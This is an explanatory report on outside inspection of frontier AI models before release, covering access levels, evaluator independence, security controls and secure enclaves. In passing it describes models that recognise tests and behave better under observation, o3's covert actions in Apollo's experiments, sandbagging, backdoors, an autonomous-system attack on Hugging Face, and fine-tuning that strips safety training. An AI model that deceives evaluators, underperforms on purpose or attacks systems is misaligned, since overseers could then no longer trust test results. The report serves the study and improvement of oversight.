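# Independent Inspection of AI Systems Before Release: Access, Evaluator Independence and the Example of Aviation

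## Outside testing of AI models before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. The company that trains it, the developer, also decides when to release it to the public. Since GPT-4's launch in 2023, OpenAI and several competitors have let outside organisations test some models before making that decision. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model deceives the people it works for. Most of this testing depends on agreements with the developer, which can refuse it, shorten it or limit what the testers see.

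### From training to the release decision

Two Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a fairly typical path to release. The names date from version 5, when Anthropic described Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model in its system card (the safety report a developer publishes about a model). Fable was for general use and had safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos did not have those safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners.

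The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. At intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The developer's staff can test a checkpoint or use it internally long before anyone else can.

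Anthropic repeatedly runs its own tests before releasing a model. Its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has separate parts for these tests, external testing and the release decision, which the company makes under its own safety policy. Many of the conclusions are judgements. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. It added that external testing by METR, a research nonprofit, had produced consistent findings. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

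Before release, the developer adds safeguards, including trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. A refusal does not show what the model could have done, so testers sometimes use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. Outside testers supply evidence, but the company alone decides whether to release the model. It may hold a model back from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

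Outsiders usually become involved at the late checkpoints. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what they do. Some run their own evaluations. For GPT-5 they received early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Subject specialists tried out biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods without running tests. OpenAI chose that arrangement for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, when it examined how dangerous a hostile user could make the model by retraining it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat such experiments.

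### Evaluation, audit, inspection and certification

Most of the work just described is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor might check, for instance, whether a company ran the safety tests that its own policy requires. The gpt-oss review was closer to an audit than to an evaluation. Inspection is the broad term for any examination of a model or its developer by an outside person or body, public or private, and it can include both evaluations and audits. Certification is a formal finding that a product meets set requirements, and in many industries nobody may sell the product without it.

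Outside testing of AI models does not yet amount to certification, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025. The institute judged the science too young to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses.

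Who does the assessment also matters. In a first-party assessment, the developer assesses itself. In a second-party assessment, the assessor is a customer or another organisation with an interest in using the product. A third-party assessor is independent of both. AI companies tend to use "third party" for any outside organisation, including one they pay and bind by contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published refer to the third-party assessor as "Supplier".

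### Who the testers are

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It has begun to assess companies as well as single models. One example is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which developers shared their most capable internal models. Apollo Research (2024) describes itself as an evaluation organisation concerned with deceptively aligned AI, meaning models that appear to share their developer's aims while pursuing others.

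The other two main testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built up its testing team since November 2023 and covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, concentrates on national security. Government testers can use classified information about threats in their evaluations, which private groups generally cannot.

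### What the voluntary agreements promise

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterward and joint research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

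These commitments are useful, and more than 40 evaluations is a substantial record. But the announcement mentions no minimum testing period, duty to publish results or power to delay a release. NIST says the purposes are information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do.

A month later President Trump signed an executive order that also made review voluntary. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most powerful models before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The administration settled the details of its cybersecurity tests in August. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official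 would not immediately explain how the government would report the results. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise tests models before release with the companies' cooperation. It offers both to check developers' safety claims independently and to act as their "constructive partner", giving feedback they can use to strengthen safeguards.

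The newest promise came from frontier developers, which committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as its first embedded assessors, who work inside the company. Their published terms are unusually specific, so readers can see how much control OpenAI keeps.

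### What the developer still decides

The developer decides whether a test happens. Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5, but in September 2026 it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the developers were American companies, and called it standing policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the account when Kelly wrote.

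On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news. American developers may therefore give UK AISI early access again, though the reported reversal does not oblige them to. The pressure to withhold access came from a government, so it would be unfair to attribute it to the companies' reluctance. If the reports are right, the pressure worked because British access depended on the developers' consent, which a third party could persuade them to withhold.

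The developer also chooses the timing. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If those raise concerns, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards. The deepest tier takes several weeks. It includes full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps human users. A tester with two weeks before launch could finish the first tier and perhaps start the second. METR complained that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

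Outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, even with more time for testing, because a model can do damage while the developer is using it internally. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than any final-checkpoint test.

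The developer again decides what the tester sees, and some kinds of access can reveal much more than others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week stay. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and may read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts of past runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each staff member. Transluce states that this is not comparable to employee-like access.

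In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

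That may happen, but the early signs from Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI are poor. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI, studying models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

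Testers can also have financial ties to the developer. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors payment or free model use, whatever their results, and some decline. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace.

The last decision is about publication. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, an assessor must submit any publication for written approval. The terms of the agreement are confidential, as are the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date and anything the assessor discovered by using that model. An assessor who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI then kept for internal use would need the company's permission to tell the public.

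The 2026 pilots loosen some of these restrictions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and may disclose which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. OpenAI can still ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. METR similarly let the participating companies approve what non-public information it could disclose in its risk report.

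These dependencies remain even when the developer behaves well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given testers far more than any law they cite required, and either could give less next time. What would allow an inspector to start without an invitation, have enough time and access to reach a finding, be paid by someone other than the developer, and publish without the developer's approval?

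## What each kind of access lets an inspector find

To examine a frontier model, an inspector needs the model itself, the developer's records about it and enough time to use both. A developer can provide plenty of one and little of the others, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time separately. In these evaluations, one serious mistake is a false negative, where the tester misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

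### The model, the records and the time

With black-box access to a model, the inspector sends inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written next. With white-box access, the inspector can examine the whole system. That includes its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result.

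Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four groups: the training data, the settings of the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations and its safeguards. A developer can disclose little or much about each. For its own evaluations, the least it can offer is statements about the results without supporting detail, as OpenAI did when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. A fuller disclosure describes the methods, the number of samples and the margins of error. The fullest includes complete reports and transcripts, which let the inspector check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

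The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to write new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer period can delay the release. The developer may also still be changing the model during that time, so the version the inspector tests may differ from the one released.

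More access in one area can partly make up for less in another. For instance, an inspector who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer samples, and so less time. But even with the full training data, an inspector with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only on a particular input.

The Code asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and does not say what that means in practice. It does name three standards that could qualify. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. (These differ from AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence that an audit can give.)

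| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the raw reasoning; the inspector can switch filters off | Mostly basic, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds run-time settings and a detailed account of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 | "The state of the art" |
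| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | "More innovative" |

The paper's mapping to the Code is its own interpretation, and it warns that following "best practice" does not necessarily ensure compliance. Even AL1 requires more access than some outside testers have received, as the week with Sonnet 4.5 shows. For AL2, the paper combines separate precedents, such as OpenAI having previously offered fine-tuning and output probabilities, and takes the view that developers could offer this level today. It identifies no outside evaluator known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

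### What the outputs show

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model can break into computers. The inspector asks it to find and exploit a flaw in a practice server, and the model declines.

An inspector with black-box access to the finished product now knows how it responds to that request in those words. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works whatever the system's design. But the inspector cannot yet tell why the model declined. The model may lack the skill, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the model.

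If the developer lets the inspector switch the filters off and the model still declines, the refusal comes from the model. The inspector can then test a helpful-only model, which will attempt the task. Its score shows roughly what a criminal could get from the model after defeating the safeguards. The inspector must still test the release version to learn how well its safeguards hold.

Now suppose the helpful-only model tries and fails. Its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, may show that it found the flaw and then mistyped a command, which a patient attacker could correct. The trace may instead show the model deciding to do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The score would be the same in both cases, so reasoning traces are among the most useful things a developer can share. However, a model can leave out of its trace something that affected its answer.

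With access to checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, an inspector can run the same test on each and see when an ability appeared and whether it vanished after safety training. A sudden drop in the score at that stage would be a reason to look further, since the training may have hidden the ability without removing it.

### What a run without failures proves

If the inspector runs 3,000 trials of the release version's safeguards and sees no failure, those safeguards could still fail many times once millions of people use the model.

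Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that limit allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but the inspector can't tell from these trials. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the inspector would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

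Even this result assumes that the trials are independent and that the inspector recognises every failure, and a real test may not meet these conditions. If the trials consist of 300 prompts run ten times each, and the model nearly always responds the same way to a repeated prompt, the inspector has closer to 300 independent trials. The ceiling on the failure rate then rises to 1 in 100, or 100,000 failures a day. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the ceiling.

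The trials must also be a fair sample of real use. This is hardest to arrange for deliberate misuse, because attackers keep changing the request until something works. A low failure rate among ordinary users is weak evidence of how long a determined attacker would need to succeed.

Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it will after release, with the same safeguards and settings. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

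### Changing the model and looking inside it

In January 2024, when all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny part of the inputs a language model accepts, and their choice of inputs biases the result. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

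Some testers now receive reasoning traces and model versions with fewer safeguards, as they did for GPT-5. The argument for giving inspectors more access depends on what they can do with fine-tuning, output probabilities and the model's internals.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the inspector chooses. With the practice server, the inspector could train the model on a few solved exercises and repeat the test. A sharp improvement would suggest that safety training had suppressed the ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An inspector who cannot fine-tune will struggle to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what customers could do if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

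With this method, enough training can teach a model something new, and then the test no longer measures what the developer built. It also requires settings that the developer's engineers may have spent weeks or months finding, and an inspector who receives them can begin at once. This is one reason Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, documents, data and internal findings around the model.

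Output probabilities help inspectors find rare failures. If a model gives the opening phrase of a forbidden answer a probability of 1 in 50,000, an inspector who samples answers would need 50,000 attempts on average to see that phrase once. An inspector with access to the probabilities can check the phrase directly. But harmful answers can be worded in many ways, and the inspector will only check the wordings that come to mind.

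Gradients make the search less dependent on the inspector's imagination. The inspector picks an output that the model should never produce, uses gradients to calculate which change to the input would make that output more likely, makes the change and repeats. Prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so human testers would almost certainly never try them. Casper and colleagues claim that gradient searches and human testers each find failures that the other misses. They concede that gradients are harder to use with text than with images, and that prompts written by people were among the most effective attacks on language models.

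Activations can reveal what information a model has about a situation. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter a user's opinions. A black-box tester can tell the model that the user is a conservative or a liberal and compare the answers. A white-box tester can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier cannot do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics, though not proof, since the information might be there in a form the classifier missed. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading activations were imperfect in 2024.

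Deeper access gives an inspector more ways to look for a fault, and sometimes positive evidence that one is absent, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. Casper and colleagues say that a rigorous audit needs white-box and outside-the-box access, but that such access is not enough on its own. They also warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating trust that the evidence does not support. Readers can guard against this only if the inspector says exactly what access the developer gave. The usual labels are not precise enough. For example, Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box.

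### When a model recognises the test

Black-box results are no longer guaranteed to be faithful to a frontier model's behaviour in practice, because some of these models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* described black-box results as having this guarantee, and one could still argue then that it gave them a special advantage.

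If the model behaves differently once it suspects a test, the 3,000 clean trials show only how it behaves under observation, and running more of them does not help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, makes this problem its main argument for deeper access. It urges evaluators to assume that the problem is always present and affects every black-box result.

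The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, edited the reasoning of the model o3 as it worked. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model misbehaved in every condition, so an ordinary test would have caught the problem but seriously understated it. An evaluator with standard black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it required changing the reasoning partway through.

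Reading a model's written reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, but references to a test in its written reasoning in 0.8%. The higher figure depends on how well Anthropic's tools interpret activations, and an outsider without access to the activations cannot check it.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need, at minimum, the ability to fine-tune the model and access to its raw reasoning, its activations, the relevant tools and versions with reduced safeguards. These span all three levels of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Apollo also proposes a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever a developer's own staff used to evaluate a model, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. This would cover steering, in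 which researchers adjust a model's activations, in this case to make it treat a test as real use. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase.

Apollo Research sells evaluations of this kind, so it stands to gain from wider access. The argument is still strong, because much of the evidence comes from developers. If Anthropic needs activations and steering to judge its own model, an outsider probably could not confirm the judgement without them. But under parity, an inspector who receives only the methods that the developer used will miss the problems those methods miss, and a developer that tests little would have to give inspectors little access.

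### What developers fear

Developers have a serious objection to granting such access. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has most of what the developer spent heavily to build, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. Even without theft, an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

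Sharing a model's weights with outsiders can lead to leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Grey-box access carries risks too, since researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's internal structure from the output probabilities it returned.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out frontier developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum says that appropriate access means "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and weights, and that assessors should prove they can keep secrets before they receive any. For open-ended testing, it says that a representative version of the model and existing documents "may be sufficient", and that a version with limited safety training may be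 helpful.

Giving people only the access their task requires is a standard security principle. Few inspectors would object to it, but they and developers may disagree over who decides what a task requires. An inspector who suspects a backdoor may need the model's activations but be unable to justify the request until after seeing them. If the developer decides, it can refuse for good security reasons or bad commercial ones, and outsiders cannot tell which. Casper and colleagues note that developers also have reasons unrelated to theft for limiting access, such as the embarrassment or legal liability a bad finding could bring.

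The most detailed attempt to separate the dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and includes a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little. The table gives a selection of these ratings, with a dash where the paper gives none.

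| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and see outputs | Medium | Low | – | High |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium |

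Even ordinary queries carry risks, because someone can use a model's answers to train an imitation or to practise getting round its safeguards. Different kinds of deep access carry different risks and need different precautions. For example, an inspector who studies activations does not need permission to alter the weights, and one who fine-tunes a model can work on an isolated copy that never reaches the public.

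Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls. To prevent theft, they suggest security screening of staff, logs of every session and working environments that block exports. To prevent access from remaining after an inspection, they suggest credentials that expire automatically. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most procedures and contracts, and developers alone responsible for the technical controls. This is practical, but it means that the developer builds the inspector's working environment and can shut the inspector out of it.

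The matrix is a starting point for negotiation, but its value as evidence is limited. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. The ratings estimate how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how often evaluators leak. Google provided funding for the project. The study also excludes government regulators, so it does not show how much a state inspector could safely see.

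### Deep access without handing over the model

An inspector can often use a model's internals without holding a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and the inspector sends in programs to run there. In their comparison, the inspector could use every white-box technique they list and would lose only the ability to copy the weights.

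Such a system is hard to build because some harmless-looking calculations would let a clever user reconstruct the weights from the results. The developer therefore needs to be able to object to particular requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling these objections but do not say who should run it, which is an important omission. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI makes these decisions itself.

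Inspectors can also work on site, in a secure room at the developer's premises and on the developer's machines, and leave with their notes but not the data. This is slower and more expensive than remote access, but more flexible, because inspectors can work directly with the weights and try an idea without waiting for someone to add a feature to an interface. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions from other industries: document review rooms, escorts, screening and temporary accounts. They also suggest a dedicated liaison at the developer to reduce the burden on its staff.

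Clean teams come from company mergers. Two competitors that plan to merge may need to compare prices or customer lists before the law allows them to share them. They appoint a small group, often outsiders, who see both sets of data and report only agreed conclusions. An inspectorate could similarly let a few people see one developer's training methods, keep them away from its competitors' files for a period, and have them report their findings without the trade secrets. This would address the worry about methods passing between companies, but it would do little against a hacker who steals a team member's password.

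Developers already run similar risks with their own employees, who know more than a visiting inspector would and often move to competitors. Casper and colleagues argue that well-enforced legal duties could reduce the risk from auditors to a comparable level. They add that it is unclear whether developers could enforce those duties on outsiders as well as on staff without new law.

#### Secure enclaves

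The most ambitious proposal would let a developer and an inspector run a test together without revealing the model to the inspector or the test to the developer. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area within a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, using secrets the manufacturer built in. The developer and the inspector each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model, and the inspector sends in the test. The software runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

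OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, an open-source library that manages the process. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a researcher proposes questions remotely. The researcher first writes the test using mock versions of the model and data. The owners of the real model and data then review the code before it runs.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report on the first trial with a frontier developer, a tiny 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a set of biology questions stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people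 spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with something valuable. The software also could not yet hide the model's architecture from the researcher.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, with evaluations designed to hide the model's weights from the evaluator and the questions from Google (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with questions of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, this was the first time both sides had protected real confidential material in this way.

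*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges two unsolved problems. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it using open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. Google's own service also verified the fingerprint, which weakens the protection because Google owned the model, ran the cloud computers and was the party not supposed to see the questions. AVERI accepted the setup knowing that it could not inspect all the code.

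The test also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) judged that the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it would suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues now say that the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review, and that the computing overhead is below 5%. The two views are compatible, because the overhead is small on one processor but nobody has yet demonstrated the method on large clusters, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. The timing of encrypted traffic between machines may also leak information, a problem the 2024 team listed for future work.

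A more basic limitation for inspectors is that the Google pilot covered only black-box testing. It protected a set of questions and their answers, but the evaluators did not fine-tune the model, use its gradients or study its activations. The pilot made the testing more trustworthy because the developer could not train on the questions, but it did not give evaluators deeper access to the model. An enclave could in principle run white-box tests too, but neither pilot attempted this on a production model.

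The same tools can make a developer's records available for inspection. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders investigate a language model's non-public training data without seeing the data. NIST is also collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Neither project requires frontier developers to take part.

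### How much access an inspection needs

Bills and campaigners sometimes call for "unrestricted access". Access that was truly unrestricted would have to cover every relevant version of a model, including early checkpoints and models that the developer uses only internally. The inspector could run those versions with and without safeguards, fine-tune them and study their internals. The inspector could also talk to the developer's staff and see its records, including the training data and the full results of its own tests. The inspector would decide when the work was finished, regardless of the launch date, and would have enough computing power to repeat a surprising result.

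Inspectors could have unrestricted access without being allowed to take the weights away. Such access would need a rule that someone other than the developer decides whether a security objection justifies refusing a request.

Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators obtain model weights for high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the company, for example as employees. Restricting access this way may be sensible for security, but it also means that the inspectors with the most access may be the least independent.

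Many inspections need much less than full access. To check whether a filter blocks a known list of dangerous requests, an inspector needs only the finished product and the list. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and for models that pose little systemic risk, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. They reserve AL3 for the largest jumps, for cases where the release decision depends on the result, and for times when privacy-preserving tools can make white-box access safe. Matching access to risk limits how many people handle the weights, which reduces the chance of theft.

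But someone has to judge the risk before the inspection starts, and the developer, which knows the model best, may sincerely describe an update as minor and be wrong. An inspector who begins at AL1 therefore needs the power to move to a higher access level when a result looks odd. For example, if the new model did worse than its predecessor at breaking into the practice server, the inspector should be able to fine-tune the model and examine its activations before the release, without first proving that it was sandbagging.

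## How far an inspector must take the developer's word

Even with full access to a model, an inspector cannot learn from testing it whether managers followed the developer's release rules, whether staff already use a more capable version, or exactly how the developer trained it. To find out, the inspector has to examine the developer's records and question its staff, or else take the developer's word.

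Even experienced testers take a good deal on trust. Anthropic cited METR's findings in support of its own low risk rating for Claude Fable 5.1. In a summary of its pre-release work on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted configuration, METR (2026) said it had relied mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's draft of the summary. METR disclosed all this and called the assessment preliminary, but its agreement with Anthropic is weak confirmation because so much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

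### How an accurate test can mislead

A test can give an accurate result for the model inspected that does not hold for the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways it can happen. A developer usually has many versions of its models at once, including early checkpoints, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the inspector may see only the best-behaved version. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm when other software links its actions into one long task. The company may also protect its public service well but its training servers poorly, so that a thief can steal the weights and avoid every safeguard the inspector tested.

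The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company: its models, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records are useful because a large training run needs many chips. If an auditor compares the computing power a company has with the uses it reports, a large gap could mean that the company has not disclosed a model. The paper calls this compute accounting and describes it as technically difficult. For governance, the auditor reads release checklists and decision records, then asks staff whether people follow them.

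### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
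| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in secrecy protocols and standard methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if significant investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

At AAL-1 the auditor queries several versions of one system, reads its reasoning and switches its filters on and off. The company adds some documents and written statements about matters such as training. This should catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. It will miss abilities that take skill to elicit, practices that differ from the paperwork, and undisclosed models. The auditor accepts the company's statements largely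 at face value, so deliberate concealment would probably succeed. The paper concedes that some other fields would not call this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides grey-box access, samples of its training logs, records of how it allocates computing power and its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and interviews staff in several departments. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying, so a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud could escape notice.

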